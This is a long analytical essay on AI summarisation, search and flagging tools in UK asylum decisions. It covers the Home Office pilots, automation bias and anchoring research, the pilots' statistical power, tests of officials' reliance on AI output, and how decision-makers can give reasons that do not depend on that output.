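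An interpreter may change a neutral question so that it is no longer neutral when the applicant hears it. UNHCR found problems with interpreting in half of the interviews it observed. Some interpreters summarised answers or started exchanges of their own. A short question about one difference is easier to interpret than a paragraph listing three. The official should also consider whether interpretation caused the difference, especially if the two records had different interpreters.

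A tool that searches only for contradictions gives the official a biased sample of the file. Suppose 38 of 40 pairs of statements agree. The official sees the two that conflict and a few false flags, but no passages in which the applicant gave the same unusual detail twice. The designers could correct this by showing matching passages beside the conflicting ones. They should avoid a total such as "95 per cent consistent", because officials would soon treat it as a credibility score. Matches prove little by themselves, since an applicant can rehearse a false account.

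### Facts that nobody explored

Gaps in an applicant's account may be more useful to flag than contradictions. In 19 of UNHCR's 60 interviews, the full basis of the claim was still unclear at the end. Tuckett's inspectors found that officials had not adequately explored material facts and, in some interviews, had asked applicants to limit their responses. According to his report, poor practice in the original interview caused up to 75 per cent of the supplementary interviews in February 2025.

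A tool could compare a transcript with the questions the official will have to decide. It might report that Selam has described the arrest but that nobody has asked whom she fears now, or whether she could live safely elsewhere in Ethiopia. It could also find answers that nobody followed up. The Home Office gives the example that "he hurt me" might mean "he raped me", and tells officials to treat such phrases as a signal for sensitive questioning, without assuming what the applicant means. The tool could avoid that assumption by quoting the phrase and noting that no later question returned to it, whereas a flag reading "possible undisclosed rape" would already be an interpretation.

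A tool needs to search separately for missing evidence that may help the applicant. In DS's case, it could point the official to DS's psychiatric history. If an applicant mentions a hospital letter that is not in the file, the tool could suggest asking for it. It can do both without finding that the account is true.

Flags for unexplored facts are hard to test because someone has to decide what a complete interview would have covered. Experienced interviewers could mark the unexplored facts in old transcripts and compare their lists with the tool's, but they will disagree with each other about some of the facts. The tool might also miss a risk that no one asked about and the applicant never mentioned, so the official can't treat its list as complete.

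### Experiments on AI that asks

The case for suggesting questions rests partly on experiments in which an AI system's questions helped people think. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry and colleagues (2023) gave 204 people statements on divisive subjects and asked whether the reasoning was logically valid. Some participants received an AI explanation of the reasoning, some received the same explanation reframed as a question, and others received no help. Those who received questions were better at identifying flawed reasoning than either other group.

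Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which shows the evidence for and against each hypothesis the user is considering, without making a recommendation. An official looking at Selam's dates could consider a calendar conversion, a typing error, two separate arrests or an invented arrest, and the tool would list the passages relevant to each. This suits refugee decisions because it makes the official consider innocent explanations alongside suspicious ones. However, the tool may offer no evidence for an explanation that neither the official nor the model has suggested.

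Le and colleagues tested a version of this proposal in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), using house price estimates. People who examined evidence for different hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation. However, they were slightly more likely to reject the AI's help when it was right.

Experiments from 2025 suggest that such help makes people think harder, with some drawbacks. In *"It makes you think"*, Drosos and colleagues gave 24 people an AI-assisted shortlisting task. Some saw brief critiques of the AI's suggestions, along with alternatives. These could prompt critical thinking, but people's experience of them depended on factors such as the task's urgency. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts and colleagues compared an AI that recommended investments with one that responded to the user's own reasoning. The responsive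 version fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommendations gave people more new ideas and took less mental effort.

These results support the idea only indirectly. An investor answers a question alone, whereas an asylum official passes it through an interpreter to a person whose safety may depend on the reply. The experiments on logic and house prices also had correct answers to score people against. A question that helps the official reconsider could therefore sound like an accusation when put to the applicant, so a tool may need different wording for each. It could ask the official "What could explain both dates?" and suggest inviting Selam to talk about them.

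### What interview scripts do to listening

Home Office officials already use semi-scripted interview guides as prompts. More than 80 per cent of the decision-makers who answered Tuckett's survey found the guides helpful, especially for filling gaps in their training. Staff and outside organisations told inspectors that the guides created a risk that interviewers wouldn't listen to applicants, and the case files suggested that this was happening. Tuckett doesn't say how many interviews were affected or compare interviews with and without a guide, so part of the problem may come from inexperience or limited interview time.

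The two findings are compatible. An official who is unsure what to ask next will welcome a list of questions. But an applicant who has just mentioned a cousin's arrest may then be asked about travel documents because that is the next item on the list. Officials can accurately report that a tool helps them without knowing what it prevented the applicant from saying.

UNHCR reached a similar conclusion about the Home Office's interview support tools. It thought they could greatly improve preparation and questioning, but found that in some cases they might limit the disclosure of relevant information. It recommended guides that begin with open questions, followed by probing and clarifying ones. The Home Office agreed to update the tools.

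AI-generated questions could repeat the problem and be more persuasive than a standard guide, which is plainly generic. A question that quotes the applicant's file looks as though someone has already decided it matters. Questions about discrepancies also tend to concern narrow details, which belong late in an interview. If the official starts with them, the applicant may spend the first half hour on dates.

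The interview models that UNHCR favours begin with preparation and rapport, then let the applicant give a free account before the official explores particular points. A tool could also wait until the free account is over before showing its suggested questions, and remove any that the applicant has already answered. Selam's question might never appear, because she may well say that her arrest happened in Hidar when she describes it in her own words.

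## How far decision-makers rely on AI output and how to measure it

How officials use a summary, a search answer or a flag partly determines whether it stays provisional. Officials in the Home Office's pilots said, when asked, that the tools had not influenced them. This is weak evidence, because people often can't tell what has influenced them. Experiments are more informative, although their results are mixed.

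### Automation bias, anchoring and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Officials show it when they copy "four days" from the summary about the man in the cellar into a decision letter without opening answer 47, or when they do not look for a psychiatric history because the summary does not mention one.

Anchoring is the influence of a first impression on later judgement. An official who starts with a summary that says "four days" may read the whole transcript and still see "three days, maybe four" as a departure from that figure. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies in which judges showed anchoring without any AI. Reading the source material is the obvious remedy for automation bias, but doing so after reading the summary may be too late to prevent anchoring.

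Selective adherence means accepting advice only when it fits one's prior view. An official who already doubts Selam may focus on the flag about her two dates and ignore the note that they match in the Ethiopian calendar.

A common way to measure reliance is to count how often people agree with the AI. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias this way. The count is hard to interpret unless one also knows how often people would have agreed anyway. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) offers a useful model of the problem, in which a judge has a default decision for each case and some probability of following the algorithm instead. In a simplified version, let *a* be the share of cases in which the judge's own view matches the recommendation, and *r*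 the share in which the judge follows the recommendation regardless. Then:

agreement = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*

A judge who agrees with the algorithm in 80 per cent of cases could be ignoring it and reaching the same view independently (*r* = 0, *a* = 0.8), or deferring to it in half of cases and independently agreeing in 60 per cent of the rest (*r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.6).

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists who estimate the proportion of tumour cells in a sample, distinguishes automation bias from anchoring by comparing each person's work with and without AI. It treats new errors made with the AI as automation bias, and a systematic shift from the person's own estimate towards the AI's as anchoring. If a pathologist first says 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 70 and changes to 55, the estimate has moved halfway to the AI's. The new estimate may be more accurate, so anchoring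 and errors need to be counted separately.

### How an accurate summary can influence a decision

These measures apply only when the AI gives an answer. A summary of an asylum interview can make a refusal more or less likely without giving one.

Suppose a tool produced two summaries of DS's interviews. One opens with his earlier claims in Hungary and Italy and the different ages he gave, and doesn't mention the Taliban until its third paragraph. The other opens with the killing of his uncle and mentions the earlier claims at the end. Even if every sentence in both is true, an official who starts with the first may read the transcript looking for more inconsistencies, while one who starts with the second may read it to find out what happened to the family.

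Leaving a fact out of a summary can influence an official more than putting it last, even if the official also reads the transcript. When the official reaches the fact, on page 31 for example, nothing marks it as important, and its absence from the summary suggests that it is unimportant.

Researchers can detect some changes in framing by examining the summaries themselves. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examines how a model changes the framing of a source when summarizing it, which could bias the reader. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) estimates how often generated news summaries frame a story, using labels from a panel of language models checked against a smaller set of expert labels. It classifies summaries only as framed or not framed, so it doesn't distinguish harmless emphasis from damaging emphasis. Only a test with readers can show whether a change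 in emphasis changes their decisions.

### Experiments with officials, judges and law students

The best-known experiments on public decision-making did not find automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's. A second study found the same, but participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, whatever its source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A third study, with civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system, which may have made the civil servants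 more careful.

The null result does not show that officials check AI summaries in asylum cases, because it only compares trust in a computer with trust in a person. An official who accepts summaries from colleagues and machines alike, without reading the transcript, would show no automation bias on this measure.

Dutch police officers also resisted some advice. *'Just like I thought'* tested a realistic mock predictive policing system on a sample of officers, who trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to trust. This selective trust is encouraging if the officer is right and the software is wrong, but better software will not help much if the officer is biased, because the officer will mainly follow recommendations that match what they already think.

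Snow interviewed public officials about algorithmic tools for *From satisficing to artificing* and found a similar pattern. Most described combining the tool with their own judgement, some described avoiding it and few described deferring to it. These interviews have the same weakness as the Home Office's, since an official who defers without noticing will describe that as using judgement.

The most relevant experiment for work on case files comes from Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026). *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes a tool they built for a Los Angeles court that receives up to 30,000 debt collection requests a year, most of them undefended. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The tool shows the reviewer whether each requirement seems to be met and quotes the passages it relies on. Software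 looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any it cannot find.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. About half of the students, chosen at random, had the tool. The files averaged about 55 pages, roughly the length of a long asylum interview. Students with the tool were 25.9 per cent faster and, averaged across requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They caught most of the tool's mistakes. On several requirements they accepted a few mistakes that unaided students avoided, but the benefit from correct recommendations outweighed this loss.

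The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. Errors about the date of the last payment, for example, fell by 47 per cent. The gains in accuracy and speed were not statistically significant for tracing who had owned the debt, which required more reasoning. Only six cases had a defect in the chain of ownership, and students found half of them with or without the tool. Finding that a quotation exists in the file does not show that a document is missing from it.

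Helping an asylum official find every mention of an arrest is similar to helping someone find a payment date, but judging whether the account of the arrest is credible is a different task, with no known correct answers. Worledge and colleagues could measure accuracy because at least three research assistants had independently labelled each case. The study also tested students rather than experienced staff, and gave them a checklist that the court does not use.

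Summaries did worse in another trial. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI summaries, with AI highlighting or with no help. Highlighting cut the time needed by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, as Worledge and colleagues report. These results may not apply to asylum interviews, because a lawyer has already organised a complaint, while an interview transcript can run to 50 pages in no clear order. They still strengthen the case for testing an index or highlighted transcript against a summary, since highlighting keeps the original words in front of the reader.

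Field trials with judges are rarer. Conzo (2026) reports in *Your Honor* that Ben-Michael and colleagues studied American judges who received algorithmic advice for a period and found that AI did not always improve human decisions. In a much larger trial, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with training on how to use it, the second received the assistant with a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

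Specific training increased judges' use of the assistant fourfold compared with the general course. Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases, an estimated 6.3 per cent more at the median level of exposure, and their appeal rates fell slightly. In the chat logs, trained judges used the assistant more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. This is good evidence that training can change how officials use a tool. It is weaker evidence about reliance, because an error that a judge repeated from the assistant would appear in the data only if it affected an appeal or the measured quality of the writing.

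### Deciding first or checking the sources

An authority that wants to limit over-reliance can make officials form a view before they see the AI output. It can also show the output first and make them check it against the source material.

The first approach is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance on AI significantly more than explanations did, but people liked them less, and they mostly helped those who already enjoy effortful thinking. An authority that adopts this approach might therefore impose an unpopular step that does little for the officials most likely to over-rely on AI.

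Delaying the use of AI also means losing its early help. In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students used AI either from the outset or only as a final editor, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Daniel Schwarcz, who co-ran the trial, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that he considers damage to lawyers' judgement and development the most important risk of AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that students who used AI early produced better work more quickly, and that the benefit could continue after they lost access, though the overall effect on reasoning was complex. The students had no applicant whose account they might prejudge, so the trial does not show how much an early summary would anchor asylum decision-makers.

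To form a view before seeing the AI summary, an asylum decision-maker has to read the transcript, which leaves the summary useful only as a reminder. This is less of a drawback for officials who conducted the interview themselves, because they heard the account directly. In Tuckett's survey, 184 of 252 decision-makers said their unit always or often had the same official conduct the interview and decide the claim. Such an official could write three or four lines about the basis of the claim straight after the interview, before seeing the summary.

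Forming a view before reading the AI summary does not protect an official against selective adherence, and may encourage it. An official who has written "vague about the Taliban" will readily accept a summary that is also vague, just as the Dutch officers accepted advice that matched their intuition. A better first note would record what the applicant said and what remains unclear, and leave the judgement on credibility until later.

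Checking sources is easier to accept because it resembles ordinary legal work. The students in Los Angeles had citations and still saved time. Worledge and colleagues also cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while explanations that let them verify the evidence could reduce that reliance. But references help officials check only what the summary contains, and officials can open them all without thinking about what they say.

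The approaches can work together if, for a disputed fact, the official opens the numbered answer first, writes down what it says and only then compares it with the summary. Doing this for every sentence would be tedious, but checking five or six facts likely to decide the claim might take ten minutes. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement with asylum officials.

### What the UK pilots could detect

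For both ACS and APS, the Home Office had reviewers use Calibre, its quality assurance system, to check a "dip-sample" of decisions from each group. It concluded that neither tool had affected quality. The sample sizes are not public, but they cannot have exceeded the number of cases that officials logged.

A power calculation shows how large an effect a comparison could have detected. For two groups of *n₁* and *n₂* cases and a rate near *p*, the smallest reliably detectable difference is approximately:

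(1.96 + 0.84) × √[ *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n₁* + 1/*n₂*) ]

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. About half of the asylum decisions that the Home Office checks are satisfactory, so *p* is about 0.5. If reviewers had checked every ACS case, 334 with the tool and 95 without, the smallest difference they could detect with that probability would be 2.80 × √[0.25 × (1/334 + 1/95)], or about 0.16.

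| Comparison | Cases with the tool | Cases without | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, if reviewers checked every case | 334 | 95 | 16 points |
| APS, if reviewers checked every case | 270 | 214 | 13 points |
| An invented dip-sample | 30 | 30 | 36 points |
| A study able to detect 5 points | 1,570 | 1,570 | 5 points |

If ACS had reduced satisfactory decisions from 50 to 40 per cent, a review of every case would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting the change, and the same is true of an improvement of that size. At the roughly 17,500 cases a month that Illingworth uses for his estimates, even a five-point change would affect about 875 decisions a month.

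Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat every case as independent. Each official decided several cases, and an official who is careless in one case tends to be careless in others. If the 334 cases came from 60 officials and the 95 from 15, and decisions by the same official had a modest correlation of 0.1, the smallest detectable difference for ACS would rise from 16 to about 20 points.

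The reviewers' scores are also unreliable. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of decisions were satisfactory, the Home Office calculated 62 per cent, and neither could reconcile the figures. When senior caseworkers checked how the specialists who normally assess quality had scored decisions, they rated only 38 per cent of those assessments satisfactory. Random mistakes by reviewers make the measured difference between the groups smaller than the true one. If reviewers correctly judge 80 per cent of good decisions and 80 per cent of bad ones, a true gap of 10 percentage points will appear as 6.

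The Open Rights Group's lawyers criticise the measure for a different reason. They think it compares only how many claims ended in the same outcome in each group, and call that inadequate. They seem to have misread it, since the evaluation refers to decisions that reviewers sustained. Still, they propose a good alternative, which is to measure how far each tool correctly identified material facts or disregarded them. A reviewer who reads only a decision letter cannot see a fact that the summary omitted, so it means little that no reviewer blamed ACS for a decision they rejected.

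There is even less evidence on how AI output influences decisions. The Home Office interviewed 11 users after the second ACS pilot and 10 after the APS pilot. None of the ACS users felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. According to the report, the summary had no potential to do so because it "does not replace any stage in the process". This reasoning is circular, and an official can complete every stage and still be anchored by the summary throughout. Even if people could detect their own bias perfectly and the 11 were a random sample, zero reports of influence among them would be compatible with influence on up to about 24 per cent of users.

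And because specialists had screened the summaries first, the ACS pilot could hardly have shown what officials do with a bad one.

The Home Office warned that these were small pilots and recommended a full evaluation after deployment. But when an MP later asked what assessment it had made of benchmarking and validation, Norris gave the numbers of logged cases and said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. Even if the methods were sensible, the sample may have been too small to support the conclusion.

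To support a claim of no harm, the Home Office would have to decide in advance how large a decline it could tolerate, then show that the data rule out anything larger. A pilot that fails to find a difference would not be enough. Worledge and colleagues set such a limit when they tested whether changing a defendant's apparent race or gender affected their tool's accuracy. They chose two percentage points in either direction and showed that the differences fell within that range.

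### Targets and interview time

How carefully officials check also depends on how much time they have and what their managers reward. In Tuckett's survey of 252 decision-makers, 211 (83.73 per cent) said senior managers and leaders prioritised quantity, 27 said both quantity and quality, and 5 said quality. In the same survey, 217 disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Managers had raised the productivity targets in July 2025, when no core unit was meeting its quality target.

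Tuckett also reports that over 80 per cent of respondents found the time for interviews insufficient. In his published table, 195 of 252 (77 per cent) disagreed that two hours were enough, or 81 per cent excluding those who said the question did not apply. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 it had allowed up to three hours where necessary, and that interviews averaged two hours and one minute.

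Seventy per cent of respondents wanted to leave within a year, but unhappy officials may have been more likely to answer the survey. Staff records partly support the survey's findings, since decision-makers typically left after about 11 months in the role in the year or so to May 2025. An official with six months' experience will find a summary especially helpful and may be less able to notice what is missing from it.

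This evidence does not prove that pressure makes officials rely more on AI, since only six respondents had used ACS, which the Home Office had yet to roll out. It does cast doubt on whether the pilots reflect daily use, because officials in a trial know that their work is being studied. An official with an ambitious weekly target who saves 23 minutes on a transcript has more reason to start the next case than to spend that time checking.

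### Whether checking uses up the time saved

The Open Rights Group's lawyers doubt that an official can check a summary fully and still save time. They conclude that officials who do save time are probably relying on the summary to a material extent.

The best reply is that knowing in advance what a claim is about saves time even for someone who reads everything. A reader who knows that the claim concerns an arrest in Addis Ababa can understand the first page about Selam's family more quickly and doesn't need to reread it later.

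The pilot figures allow a rough check on this reply. Officials took about 72 minutes over a transcript without ACS and 49 with it. If reading the summary took four of the 49 minutes, 45 were left for the transcript. For a 50-page transcript, that means 54 seconds a page instead of 86. An official could read a sparsely typed page in 54 seconds, but would have to skim a dense one. The Home Office has not published the average length of the transcripts, so this calculation does not show whether officials read them in full or skimmed them.

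The time needed for checking also depends on what officials check. They can quickly confirm that a statement in the summary is correct if it has a reference. Thirty statements at 20 seconds each would take ten minutes, leaving 13 of the 23 minutes saved. To confirm that nothing important is missing, officials still have to read the whole transcript. The dilemma is therefore much weaker for errors in what the summary states than for omissions.

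A summary lets the official read faster by telling them what to expect, but the same expectation can anchor their judgment. A summary that names the wrong persecutor could speed up the reading as much as an accurate one. A short, undated statement of the claim, placed above an index, would give the official less to anchor on, especially if it used the applicant's own words.

### Better tests

The most direct test of reliance is to give officials summaries with planted errors. Researchers would use fictional or closed cases, so that nobody's claim depended on the result. One summary might replace "men in uniform" with "police", and another might omit a rape mentioned once in the transcript. Some officials would receive a faulty summary, some a correct one and some only the transcript. If 30 per cent of officials given the faulty summary wrote that the police came, compared with 5 per cent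 of those given only the transcript, the summary would account for about 25 of those 30 percentage points.

This test needs far fewer people than a comparison of overall decision quality, because it looks for a specific and probably large effect. If 80 per cent of officials normally notice a particular fact and 60 per cent notice it when the summary omits it, about 80 officials in each group would be enough to detect the difference with 80 per cent power. The Home Office had 60 users in its first ACS pilot.

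Researchers could also ask officials to list the material facts after reading a file, then compare the lists with one that experienced caseworkers prepared. Officials might recall fewer facts from memory than they would use when writing with the file open, so a fair test would let them consult the file.

In live cases, software could record which answers and documents an official opened and when. The Open Rights Group's lawyers want an audit trail of this kind. A log can show that an official drafted a refusal before opening the transcript, or opened only the answers that the AI had cited, but not whether the official read what they opened. If managers used the logs to assess staff, officials would learn to click through every page, a real possibility in an organisation where 311 decision-makers were on performance plans. Researchers should therefore analyse the logs separately from performance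 management.

A proper trial would assign officials to a tool at random, as the Pakistani trial did with judges. This is better than switching the tool on and off between one official's cases, because habits carry over from one case to the next. The Home Office has not published how it divided officials between the groups in its pilots. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers trials in which people use an algorithm for many decisions, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* warns that a trial's design can change how judges respond to the algorithm. An official may check the first ten summaries thoroughly, find nothing wrong and stop checking by the fiftieth, so the trial should compare the first month with the sixth.

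Appeal outcomes would show whether independent judges found errors, but they can arrive years late, as in DS's case. Tuckett found that the Home Office had been unable to give units data on appeal outcomes since it changed its casework system, and that it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Refusals that the Home Office withdraws before a hearing would show errors sooner. In 2024, 74 per cent of those withdrawn by its review unit were incorrect or partly flawed. Neither measure covers wrongly granted claims, because people who are granted asylum do not appeal against the grant. A Home Office team sampled 47 grants in August and September 2025 and found that 37 contained insufficient evidence for the decision.

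Averages can also hide harm to a small group. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality in the ACS pilot, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test all characteristics. A type of claim that makes up 5 per cent of cases would have had about 17 cases in the ACS group and 5 in the comparison group. Measuring results by interview language and type of claim will therefore require either many months of data or planted-error tests on files chosen for the purpose, such as an interview in a language with few interpreters, or one in which a man keeps saying "my friend".

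## Writing reasons that do not depend on the AI output

A trial can estimate how far officials rely on AI output in general, but not how far an official relied on it in a particular applicant's case. The applicant usually has only the decision letter. An official who has used a summary or a flag can still give independent reasons in that letter, but only if he or she has considered the material evidence, has reached each finding personally, and can explain each finding from the source material.

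An official can meet one of these requirements and fail another. An official who reads the whole file but signs a software-drafted conclusion has considered the evidence but has not made the finding. One who reads half the file may form a sincere view but miss a hospital letter. One who considers all the evidence and makes the finding, but writes only "I do not find the applicant credible", gives an appeal judge no reasons to check.

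The Open Rights Group's lawyers explain that British courts examine asylum decisions especially closely because they concern fundamental rights. The courts expect the reasons to show that the decision-maker properly considered every factor that might help the applicant. An official who worked only from a summary cannot show that they considered a factor the summary left out.

Decisions to grant status need reasons too. Of the 102 adult cases that Tuckett's inspectors examined, 11 had gone through a streamlined process, and many of those had no minute explaining the decision. The Home Office replied that officials had recorded the reasons elsewhere in its casework system, and that it stopped using this process for adults in August 2025.

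### When borrowed text casts doubt on a decision

Judges copied other people's text before chatbots existed. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), a dispute over spread-betting debts, the trial judge took 94 per cent of the words in his judgment from the winning side's closing submissions. The Court of Appeal called this "thoroughly bad practice" but upheld the result because the judgment still dealt with the losing side's main arguments.

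The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach that year in *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital*, a medical negligence case. The trial judge had copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs from the plaintiffs' submissions. The Court held that copying does not by itself invalidate a judgment. A challenger has to show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge did not think about the issues and decide them independently. This judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them.

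Neither case involved AI or asylum, and Home Office officials are not judges, so the rulings apply only by analogy. Copying from an AI summary is in one respect worse than copying from submissions, because applicants do not see what ACS writes about them, whereas the losing side in *Crinion* had seen the submissions and could answer them. It is less serious in another respect, since the summary is not written to win the case.

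Copied text is also more worrying in some parts of a letter than in others. Every letter can, and probably should, use the same paragraph to explain section 32. Copying an account of the applicant's story is riskier, because it can carry a mistake into the letter. Copied findings raise the most doubt about whether the official reached them independently, especially if they would fit any applicant ("your account is vague and lacks detail"). A mistake that appears in both the summary and the letter is even stronger evidence that the official relied on the summary. For example, if the transcript uses "men in uniform" throughout, but the summary and the letter both use "police", the official probably took the word from the summary.

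Original text can also be inadequate. In the Upper Tribunal's *Mr Peter Stead v The Information Commissioner* (2026), an appeal about access to information, Judge Butler found that the First-tier Tribunal had not adequately resolved conflicts of fact or opinion, or made adequate findings to support its decision. A language model can easily produce a paragraph with this defect, which sets out the applicant's account and the country information against it, then states a conclusion without explaining why one outweighed the other.

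### A working sequence

The Open Rights Group's lawyers recommend three safeguards for ACS and APS:

- clear guidance that officials cannot rely on the tools' output alone
- technical measures that compel officials to view the source material and show them where it is
- an audit trail that records each step of the decision

These are mostly duties for the Home Office. The nearest published rules for an individual official are those for judges. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires judges to "always read the underlying documents" and to check any information from an AI tool before they use or rely on it.

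The sequence below combines these recommendations with the Home Office's rules on interviews. The steps marked "construction" come from none of these sources, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What the official does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Reads the transcript, documents and relevant country reports | Rule for judges; the lawyers want software to enforce access for officials |
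| 2. Note | Writes down what the applicant said and what remains unclear | Construction |
| 3. Consult | Opens the summary, search answer or flags | Construction |
| 4. Check | Opens the source of each point before using it | Rule for judges |
| 5. Ask | Puts any new adverse point to the applicant | Home Office interview guidance |
| 6. Write | Gives the evidence, its location and the reasoning for each finding | Courts' expectation of reasons; the precise locations are construction |
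| 7. Keep | Saves the output and a log of the steps | The lawyers' audit trail; saving the output is construction |

Besides the risk of selective adherence, there is a legal reason to keep credibility out of the note in step 2. In *Mibanga* (2005), the Court of Appeal ruled that a judge was wrong to disbelieve an asylum seeker and only then ask whether the medical evidence changed that conclusion. A decision-maker has to consider all the relevant evidence before deciding whether to believe the applicant. An official who wrote "not credible" in a preliminary note would risk making the same error. In Selam's case, it is enough to write "Arrested in Addis Ababa; dates in the two records need explaining".

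For step 4, an official needs to open the source, because asking the AI again does not verify its answer. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), better known as *Munir*, an immigration adviser had cited a Court of Appeal case called *Horleston*, which does not exist. The tribunal asked Google's AI about *Horleston*. The AI connected the case with fairness and asylum applications and named the judges who had supposedly heard it, but it named different judges when the tribunal reworded the question.

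The tribunal has since changed its judicial review claim form, and lawyers must now confirm that each authority they cite exists, can be found using the citation, and supports the point they cite it for. An official could check a summary's references in the same way. If the summary cites answer 38, the official should confirm that the statement is in the transcript, that it is in answer 38, and that it means what the summary says. The third check takes longest and catches errors that a search for a matching word would miss.

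*YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), a benefits case, shows why step 5 matters. The First-tier Tribunal did its own research and relied on the incorrect result to make findings on credibility, without letting the appellant comment on it. The Upper Tribunal held that this was procedurally unfair. It would be unfair in the same way if an official asked a chatbot about Selam's neighbourhood and held the answer against her without telling her.

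In step 7, the official needs to save the output because a second run may differ. For a search answer, the official also needs to save the query and the retrieved passages. Without them, a reviewer could not tell whether the official had asked "Is it safe for journalists?" or a more balanced question.

Reading the source material first loses much of the time ACS is meant to save. It is impossible with APS, because nobody can read all the country information before searching it. The official could instead write down the question before searching, and read the retrieved passages before the generated answer.

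### The deletion test

Crossing out the AI output, as described earlier, gives a deletion test for any decision letter. For each finding, a reviewer asks what evidence remains and how the letter gets from that evidence to the finding. Suppose that a tool has flagged Selam's two dates, and the official writes:

> You have given inconsistent dates for your arrest, more than seven years apart. This goes to the core of your claim and damages your credibility. I do not accept that the police arrested you.

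This paragraph fails because the official gives neither date and does not say where to find them in the records, so a reader who no longer has the flag would have to search the file to find out what the official meant. Even after finding the two entries, the reader could not tell from the letter why the official concluded from a difference in dates that no arrest took place, or whether the official asked Selam about it.

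A second official gives references and asks for an explanation:

> The screening record gives the date of your arrest as 12/03/2013 (question 4.1), and the interview record gives 21 November 2020 (answer 38). When I asked you about this, you explained that you had said "12 Hidar 2013" and that the interpreter passed on the month as a number. 12 Hidar 2013 in the Ethiopian calendar is 21 November 2020 in the Gregorian calendar. I accept your explanation and find that both records give the same date. This does not by itself show that the arrest took place. I consider whether it did below, with the other evidence.

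The official might never have noticed the dates without the flag, but the reasoning in the paragraph does not rely on it. Every statement comes from one of the two records, Selam's answer or a calendar conversion that anyone can repeat.

The test shows only whether the reasons depend on the AI output, so a paragraph can pass it and still be wrong. A third official might cite both entries correctly, read the first as 12 March 2013, and write that nobody would get the date of such an event wrong by seven years. That finding has its own evidence and reasoning, but it is mistaken, and it is also unfair if the official never asked Selam about the dates.

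The test also cannot show how the output directed the official's attention. Suppose Selam also said in answer 61 that a neighbour saw the arrest, but the tool flagged only the dates. The official spends the remaining time on the calendar and never asks about the neighbour. The resulting letter still seems complete with the AI output removed, like the letter that left out DS's psychiatric history. Comparing it with the note from step 2 would reveal the omission only if the note mentioned the neighbour.

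A colleague could do a more thorough check by reading the file without the AI output and listing the material facts. This would be too slow for every case, but the Home Office already checks a sample. According to figures Tuckett published, its routine sampling covered 3,040 adult decisions in the year to October 2025. If colleagues reread the files for a tenth of these, and officials had overlooked a material fact in 5 per cent of cases, they could find about 15 such cases. Officials also overlook facts without AI, so the Home Office would need to reread some cases decided without the tools to know how many omissions the tools caused.

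### Copilot in the immigration tribunals

Immigration judges may use AI in ways that the Home Office does not allow its officials to use it. An official may not use Microsoft's Copilot to write the letter refusing Selam's claim, but a judge hearing her appeal may use it to prepare for the hearing and lay out the decision.

Eastern Eye reports that the judges' training materials encourage them to use Copilot to produce case outlines and timelines. Judges can also have it list the disputed issues and put them into a decision template. Once they have written a decision, they can ask Copilot whether it fully covers the evidence and submissions. They may not use AI for analysis, and they alone are responsible for the judgment.

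HM Courts and Tribunals Service told Eastern Eye that the tool is mainly for transcribing decisions that judges dictate, and does not contribute to analysing or balancing evidence. The training materials describe much broader uses. The service may have been describing the most common use, or a different tool.

The minister Sackman (2025) said in *Courts*, a written answer to Parliament, that judges had received secure versions of Copilot after a data protection assessment. In an earlier answer, Sackman said the Judicial Office had bought 300 licences for Copilot 365 in July 2025 for leadership judges such as the Lady Chief Justice.

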